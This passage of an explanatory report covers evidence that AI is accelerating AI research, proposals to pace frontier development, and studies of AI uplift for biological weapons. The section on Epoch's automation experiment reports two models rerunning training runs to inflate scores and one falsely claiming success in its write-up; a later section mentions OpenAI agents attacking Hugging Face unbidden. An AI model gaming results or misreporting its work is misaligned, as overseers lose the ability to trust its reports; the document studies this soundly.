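METR nevertheless found signs of a doubling. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studied the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, but did not ask to try those models.

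Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The public evidence comes mostly from AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Analysis of the scores | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
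|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same models, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the interval in the first row makes the result look more certain than it is. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could show a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. That reading is much harder to defend once the unreleased models are included. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, so outsiders who followed only product launches saw less acceleration than insiders did.

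AI's share of the acceleration is harder to establish. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October. If so, Anthropic would have progressed at roughly 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now try far more ideas, while another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

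In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist suggests a rival explanation, that Anthropic may have benefited from reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. In this technique, a model attempts tasks and gets rewarded for success. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Coding agents were too weak then to be the cause. Anthropic's pace also doubled once, but a year or more later. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* confirms the earlier change, dating a 90% acceleration at the frontier to April 2024.

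This explanation fits METR's lower figure for all developers, and the public scores cannot rule it out. Progress over the next year should help distinguish the two explanations, because a one-off gain from reinforcement learning would leave Anthropic at about twice its old pace, while AI that keeps getting better at research should push the pace higher.

METR may already have evidence that settles the matter, but Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative. The company said it removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Mowshowitz says the redactions also cover METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check its finding that nothing obvious would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR admitted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

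Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts, warns that naively extrapolating compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. The extrapolation assumes that *k* stays well above *c* in the calculation above. Nobody outside Anthropic has seen enough evidence to check this assumption.

### Faster employees and faster progress

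In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. That is close to Cotra's figure of 10, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. When METR (2026) surveyed AI users in the spring, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

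The amount of code a company produces is easier to measure than the value of that code. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used that figure in several standard economic models and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as useful and concise as before, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

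A randomised experiment avoids some of these problems. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The experiment covers a single task with a clear score, and because it compares two AI models, it can't show how fast people would have worked without AI.

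In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had proposed other measures: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. It also gives a snapshot of each from inside the company. The first measure is useful for spotting a trend, but even if AI did 90% of the work, the remaining 10% could still hold up progress.

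### OpenAI's falling loss

OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released the company's record of pre-training loss, which measures a model's error in predicting text it has not seen. For a text of *N* tokens, the loss is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score zero. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on a set of OpenAI's own code and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If the figures use natural logarithms, as the formula does, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 47% between the first and last of these.

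*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI would get there from 0.76 in five to six months at the recent rate, compared with about three years at the old rate.

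The loss is falling seven times as fast as before, but that does not mean AI made research seven times faster. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. This is a plausible explanation for a sudden drop, and if it is correct, the loss should soon fall more slowly again. In Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Toby Ord suggests that the curve's shape may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. The curve is good evidence that OpenAI's internal models improved quickly in 2026, but it provides only weak evidence of the cause.

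### A research project without human researchers

If AI could already do research alone, it should be able to invent a method as good as one invented by people. Epoch AI tested this in October, in an experiment described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing time each on specialised chips to find a new post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. It compared their results with a recent human technique, unknown to both models, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes.

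GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, or 35% on a more generous assessment, but its method slowed training and seems to have copied earlier work. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, although Fable 5 claimed in its write-up that it had. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that luck would raise their scores, and their reasoning shows that they knew this was misleading. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its own, so people had to check everything.

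Two newer models probably had descriptions of the human technique in their training data, but they still failed to match it. Both coming up with a good idea and carrying it out were therefore difficult. A second Epoch study, Hong (2026), *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for its employees on tasks from Epoch's own work.

Epoch's results are compatible with METR's. METR mostly describes AI helping people who choose the ideas and notice when a result is wrong, while Epoch tested AI working without them. Epoch's test covers one invention and public models, so it doesn't rule out that an unreleased model with far more computing power would do better. But it suggests that poor research judgment was still holding back full automation in the autumn of 2026.

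### Proposals to pace the frontier

Many of the people building these systems want to be able to slow them down. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The statement did not ask any company to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

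Pachocki's article proposed a more concrete version of this. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and would not train past a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. A company could keep advancing as fast as it liked if its safety research kept up.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve and objections to using loss as a limit. Loss misses everything a model learns in reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. Kaplan illustrates this with OpenAI's models:

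| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points more than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but is weaker than both o1 and o3. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the stronger o3.

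Kaplan's second objection is that companies could change their measured loss without changing what their models can do, for example by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test. Companies also measure loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' loss curves but not their levels. Finally, a limit on loss would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also spend the waiting time finding better ways to train, and might then make a large jump as soon as the limit rose.

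Kaplan would instead combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These relate more directly to the danger but are harder to measure. METR's estimates of the research speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so two honest companies could disagree about whether they had reached a limit of 2.

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose limiting the computing power that companies use to improve capabilities. This avoids measuring the models, but someone has to decide which work counts as improving capabilities. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work than let companies avoid the limit by relabeling capabilities work. Their proposal covers a company's continuing research, whereas legal rules based on training compute usually apply to a single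 model.

All of these proposals measure models in development because the danger they address, AI improving itself without enough human oversight, arises inside the developer. Sales and effects on jobs depend mostly on released models. If a company stopped selling its best models and used them for research, its revenue growth might slow just as its capabilities improved faster. A limit tied to revenue would then give the company a reason to keep those models secret, which would widen the gap between its revenue and its capabilities.

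### When did the ability arrive?

A company can calculate a model's loss as soon as pre-training ends, but it can't use the loss to predict when a particular ability will arrive or which one will come next. Kaplan's table shows that two models with the same loss can differ greatly after reinforcement learning. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level.

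Direct tests should measure an ability better, but strong models now get nearly everything right on many of them. A saturated test shows only that the ability arrived earlier, and it can't measure further improvement. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic's most concrete tests of research tasks had begun to saturate by August, which made the company less confident in its assessment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

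Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa, Anthropic called it "plausible" in the private version that the true speedup was more than twofold, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is roughly a doubling in the rate of progress that is plausibly due to AI. Cotra interpreted METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold.

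The uncertainty is partly unavoidable, since nobody can tell from a week of data whether progress has doubled. METR compared a year of scores with the period before and still could not say how much of the change would last. It dated each model by the day most Anthropic employees got access. This puts released and unreleased models on one timeline, but the date reflects when a model was widely deployed inside the company, which may be weeks after the capability arrived.

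A rule that starts only after someone proves an ability exists will therefore start late. Companies could compensate by setting their limits lower, which would leave a margin for measurement to finish before the danger begins. If research runs at three times its old speed, a two-month delay in recognising an ability uses up as much of that margin as a six-month delay would have before.

### Objections to pacing

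Some critics share the goal but object to using loss as the measure. In *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, O’Shei (2026) argues that loss depends on details such as how a model divides text into tokens, and does not show what an agent will do with access to real systems. He would test whether agents complete tasks safely and stay within their permissions. But good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if models can tell they are being tested, so it would be risky to drop limits on capability altogether.

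Competition is a harder problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* explains that everybody may be safer if all companies slow down, but any company that slows alone loses ground. Anthropic has said it would slow or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* commented that this was obviously not going to happen. The July statement partly answers this objection by asking for the means of verification before anyone has to slow down.

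American companies and officials also fear that a slowdown would give China the lead. The best open-weight models are Chinese and less than a year behind the best American models, so if American companies stopped for a year and Chinese companies kept their pace, the Chinese companies would overtake them. Chinese companies would probably slow down somewhat without newer American models to imitate, but nobody knows by how much.

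Slowing down would also be expensive. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and investors would sell before seeing productivity figures. A pause would also delay useful models along with dangerous ones. These are good reasons to prefer limits that rise as monitoring improves, rather than an indefinite halt, provided that companies can't decide for themselves when the monitoring is good enough.

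## Biological weapons: knowledge, materials and laboratory skill

Somebody who gets instructions for a biological weapon from an AI still has to obtain the materials, get access to a suitable laboratory and do practical work that can fail even when the instructions are good. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan list these as steps that remain after AI has made the information easier to get. A new AI ability therefore does less by itself in biology than in hacking, where an agent can break into a server through a network. Any biological harm could come months or years after the ability arrives.

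Business adoption has little to do with that delay. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to change the labour market slowly because firms have to build products and reorganise their work, but they note that an attacker can skip these steps. A group with its own laboratory could start using a new model on the day it got access, even if hardly any companies used AI.

### Tests of knowledge and planning

Researchers use the word "uplift" for how much better people perform with AI than with the internet alone. The cheapest tests have no human participants and just ask the model expert questions. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026).

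Scores have risen since then. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, gives OpenAI's latest model a score of about 61% on a virology test on which experts score 21.6%. The model did worse than its predecessor on two other biology tests, and SecureBio found no distinct step change in capability. These scores exclude questions the model refused to answer, so they measure what it can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get from it.

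*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a text-based trial, compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of questions relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets that allowed a comparison, they also beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did even better on their own, so the novices weren't getting the best answers out of them. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

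Other trials ask people to write a plan, which experts then grade. Anthropic ran one in which specialists used its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Graders estimated that the specialists' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

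A small test by the company Gamow Labs found a similar weakness. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best two agents met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed they had the necessary knowledge.

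### The largest laboratory trial

Only a laboratory trial can show whether such knowledge helps people to do the work. Earlier trials had at most ten participants or covered short tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, which the research organisation Active Site ran from June to August 2025. Its 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

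Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They attempted five tasks that together model how scientists make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus that isn't known to cause disease. Participants received safety training but no instructions for the tasks. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. These models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 added for the last two weeks. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

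| Outcome | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-culture task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last of these differences is statistically significant. AI users also finished the cell-culture task about six days sooner, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models' effect was probably positive and modest, and a fivefold effect on the average novice looks very unlikely.

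The main result is weak evidence because few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. If AI had doubled the odds of completion, from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the difference.

In other respects the trial was easier than a real attempt. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the steps as separate tasks rather than as one continuous project. Success would therefore not have shown that they could make a weapon.

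### Poor technique or wrong advice?

The trial supports the argument that text-based tests overstate the danger, since models that beat most virologists on written tests did little to help novices in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. Much laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, which people get from practice and find hard to write down. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and heavy users of AI did no better at cell culture than light users.

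*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives a different explanation for some of the failures. Researchers from SecureBio and the think tank RAND read the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models, and looked closely at a task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before joining them. Choosing the pieces requires only a computer, so the models should have been able to help.

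The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many of them had requested both right and wrong pieces, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. Their success rate in the laboratory was 41%, compared with the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the original count. If all 60 had started correctly and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have succeeded. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

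According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the models of mid-2025 made several serious mistakes that 2026 models do not, and they performed much worse on badly worded questions. A new trial could therefore find more uplift. But better advice is only indirect evidence of what novices could do with it.

Most of the other evidence on newer models comes from text or simulations. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a laboratory workflow OpenAI's latest model could carry out alone, but the laboratory was simulated and the organisms were benign. Such a test can find errors in planning but can't show whether someone would contaminate a sample.

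SecureBio researchers have also criticised the idea that tacit knowledge is a single barrier. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, rank skills by how long people need to learn them:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
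| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills, which many people already have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022 alone.

The trial only partly supports them. More than half the novices learned cell culture without AI, though the researchers had expected it to require a mentor. However, only about 6% of all participants completed the three core tasks in eight weeks. Some failed because of bad advice, but a person who can perform each technique may still be unable to make a series of them work. Inexperience probably delays a determined novice by months rather than weeks, and a trained biologist hardly at all.

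### Safeguards before proof

Anthropic and OpenAI acted before they had laboratory evidence. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models, including filters against requests related to biological weapons and better protection against theft of the weights. The company could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, though it had not established that it was. In one of its planning trials, people using the model had scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet.

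OpenAI took a similar step on 17 July, announcing in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it would treat its new agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry and activate the matching safeguards. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the decision as a precaution.

Active Site's results came out in February 2026, nine months after Anthropic's decision. They covered Opus 4 itself and showed no significant advantage on the main measure. The trial could easily have missed a doubling, however, so it did not establish that the safeguards were unnecessary, even against novices. Companies had also released several newer models by then. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published the same month, called the evidence of real-world uplift mixed and noted that earlier studies had quickly become outdated.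 A company that waited for conclusive trials before adding safeguards would therefore always be relying on results for older models.

In August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% because they were stopping too much harmless work by legitimate researchers. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), the company still blocked work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could also help an attacker. Biomedical organisations can apply for the Mythos version, which has looser filters.

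Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, a level the company called CB-1. Anthropic had previously been unable to rule out that its models had this ability. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of CB-2, at which AI could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

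Anthropic reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.2 in November, after the trial with specialists. Mowshowitz agreed but complained that Anthropic had not said what result would have changed its conclusion. He also doubted that this method would catch the first model to cross the threshold. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI again placed its newest models at High for biology and chemistry. The same models reached the higher level, Critical, in cybersecurity.

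### One competent group is enough

A trial of novices measures the average effect of AI on people who are unlikely to succeed. The chance that an attack succeeds is roughly

*P* = *k* × *e* × *l*

where *k* is the chance that the attackers have the necessary knowledge, *e* the chance that they can obtain the materials and equipment, and *l* the chance that their laboratory work succeeds. The invented figures below assume that AI improves only the knowledge.

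| Attacker | Knowledge (*k*), without and with AI | Materials (*e*) | Laboratory work (*l*) | Success (*P*), without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One novice | 1%, 30% | 10% | 2% | 0.002%, 0.06% |
| A small trained group | 20%, 60% | 30% | 40% | 2.4%, 7.2% |
| A state laboratory | 95%, 98% | 100% | 90% | 85.5%, 88.2% |

AI makes the novice 30 times as likely to succeed and the trained group three times as likely, but the group's chance rises by 4.8 percentage points, about 80 times the novice's increase. The state barely needs AI to succeed. An analysis covered by ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) concludes that restricting information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that other countries mostly have to deter a state programme.

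AI's effect on the average user is a poor guide to the risk from rare attackers. Suppose AI enables only one user in a thousand to cause a catastrophe. A trial that gave AI to 77 randomly chosen users would have a 93% chance of including no such user. Active Site's trial was even less likely to include one because it excluded anyone with much laboratory experience.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and check the answers. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases, disclosed in September, in which Anthropic blocked scientists who were using Claude for risky biological research. The cases show that some users already have the skills and equipment the novices lacked, though they don't establish that any of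 the scientists meant harm.

Forecasters also expect the risk to rise less than the uplift measured in a trial. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, they estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of Active Site's trial found a fivefold uplift. That would fit the formula if materials and other obstacles still stopped most attempts. A doubling would still be alarming, because a single outbreak could kill millions of people.

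### Physical controls and the length of the delay

The delay between getting a capable model and completing a weapon is, on average,

*D* = *a* + *b* + *t*/*p*

where *a* is the time needed to obtain materials and equipment, *b* the time to learn the skills, *t* the length of one attempt and *p* the chance that an attempt works. Suppose a group of novices needs 10 months for materials and 4 for training, and that each attempt takes 3 months and works a quarter of the time. The average delay is 26 months. If better AI halves the training time and doubles the chance of success, the delay falls to 18 months, of which 10 still go on materials. A trained group with its own laboratory and supplies skips the first two terms and needs only 6 months with the same AI.

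Physical controls lengthen *a* or stop the attempt. The best known is screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer has requested a dangerous sequence. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend improving screening, tracking access to dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps in these defences. Such measures make society more resilient whether or not an attacker uses AI, and they still work if the attacker has an open-weight model.

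Gounder points to gaps in screening and to the lack of legal restrictions on some risky research. AI may also help attackers evade the screening software. SecureBio tests models for this ability, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 70% with all its biological safeguards removed. An early version with only the external filters switched off refused 2% of requests for such help. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them. Every version with the full safeguards had done so from the start.

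Governments can improve screening before a dangerous model exists, whereas software defenders often need the new model to find the flaws it will expose. But screening can only stop attackers who still have to order something. In the example with better AI, the novices have all their materials after 10 months, so a screening rule that took effect in month 12 would miss them, even though they would need another six months on average to finish a weapon. It would also miss the trained group, which had its supplies before the model arrived.

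## AI as Normal Technology, and harms that need wide adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who listed the practical obstacles to a biological weapon, compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its economic effects to take decades, and they see "both benefits and risks as arising primarily from AI deployment rather than from development". If they are right, progress in the laboratory has little direct effect on when harm occurs, and the date a capability arrives is the wrong one to plan around.

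Narayanan and Kapoor don't think AI is unimportant. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

### From a new method to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of a technology into four parts. Invention is developing new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation is developing products that use them. Adoption is when a person, team or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require firms to reorganise and laws to change. In an example from Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the World Bank, the language model comes first, then an AI code editor, then individuals who use the editor to make simple apps.

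AI diffuses most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used simple, decades-old statistical methods. Such caution is reasonable. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected what doctors already knew.

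Ordinary work also changes slowly. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Electricity did not measurably raise productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, starting with the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. The AI companies are a good counterexample to that claim. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no rapid adoption of AI for consequential tasks. About a year later, agents at Anthropic and OpenAI were writing much of the companies' code and working inside their research systems. Hospitals may still take decades to adopt advanced AI, but the AI companies, where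 a loss of control is most likely to start, have adopted it quickly.

### Limiting what AI can reach

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They distinguish capability from power, which is the ability to change one's surroundings. In their view, people lose control if a capable system first gains a great deal of power and then uses it against their wishes. Researchers who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they try to give the system good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful about preventing the system from gaining that power.

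Narayanan and Kapoor would borrow methods from computer security and engineering. Operators can give each system only the access its task requires, monitor what it does, make its actions reversible and install automatic stops. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this supervision to become a large part of many people's jobs. They also expect firms to do it largely out of self-interest, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using. If an owner asked a robot to get paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, the owner would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important.

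The optimism in "AI as Normal Technology" depends partly on AI not becoming much better at some tasks than people who use it. The paper predicts, for example, that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. If that is wrong, a system with little access could persuade its operators to give it more.

The attack on Hugging Face supports the methods proposed in "AI as Normal Technology", but not the paper's reason for expecting companies to use them. Stricter limits on access might have stopped OpenAI's agents. But nobody had promoted the agents after good behaviour in less important jobs, and customers can't reject a badly behaved prototype that never reaches the market.

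Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. The July attack showed that capable agents do sometimes cause harm nobody asked for, but it was far from a catastrophe, so it settles only part of this question.

### One argument for jobs, another for misuse

In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson accepted the economic half of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*. He noted in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and even radiologists, once thought vulnerable, had rising employment and wages. But he asked what would happen if AI began to build better AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had put the chance of this happening by 2028 at 60%. Thompson wrote that cars never turned themselves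 into fighter jets or coronaviruses. He concluded that AI's unpredictable dangers could justify extraordinary rules, including bans on selling some products.

Two weeks later, Kapoor and Narayanan answered in a second Knight First Amendment Institute essay that they had made two separate arguments. The one about jobs depends on slow diffusion, and the one about misuse depends on the offence-defence balance, which is whether a given ability helps attackers or defenders more.

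Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers can skip the slow process of adoption, so figures on growth or employment can't show when the danger from misuse starts. This concedes most of the claim that timelines for misuse risk track the arrival of capabilities. They would still date the danger from when attackers get a capability, which may be months after it first exists inside a company. They also think good defences could keep the danger small.

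Slow diffusion makes their argument about defences harder to sustain, because most defenders are organisations. Suppose AI lets attackers make *A* times as many attempts, and that an organisation that adopts AI defences cuts the success rate of attacks on it by a factor of *D*. If a share *u* of organisations has adopted them, the number of successful attacks changes by a factor of

*A* × (1 − *u* + *u*/*D*)

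If *A* is 3 and *D* is 10, AI helps defenders more than attackers, but successful attacks still triple at first and don't return to their old level until 74% of organisations have adopted the defences. If attackers concentrate on organisations without the defences, adoption has to go higher than 74%.

Kapoor and Narayanan say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk, and that the change won't be smooth by default. They cite the early internet, when worms spread faster than anyone was ready for and 15-year-olds could take down leading websites. Browsers, operating systems and patching later improved, which is encouraging about the eventual balance between attack and defense, but the most dangerous period came before defenders had caught up.

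Thompson's question about self-improvement is still open. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference in July that the framework is correct unless and until there is a discontinuity, such as AI improving itself. That exception is large, because METR has since found signs that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, and a discontinuity, if it comes, will probably begin at a company like Anthropic. Narayanan added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, which could be true even if self-improvement made AI much more dangerous.

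### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to rely mainly on resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They doubt that developers can build a model nobody can misuse, because the same request may be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it. A persuasive email could be meant to sell shoes or steal passwords, and the model has no information about which. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training protect against password theft whichever model wrote the email.

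"AI as Normal Technology" opposes nonproliferation, which means limiting how many people and companies can obtain powerful AI. Such limits would leave the market to a few companies, so a flaw in one model could affect thousands of products built on it. They also depend on a single barrier, which fails if someone steals a model's weights or finds a much cheaper way to train one.

The time that restrictions can gain depends partly on the gap between the best models and those available to anyone, which Kapoor and Narayanan put at a few months at most. Experience with Claude Mythos Preview is roughly consistent with that estimate, but also suggests that a few months can be valuable to defenders with the staff to use them, such as Mozilla.

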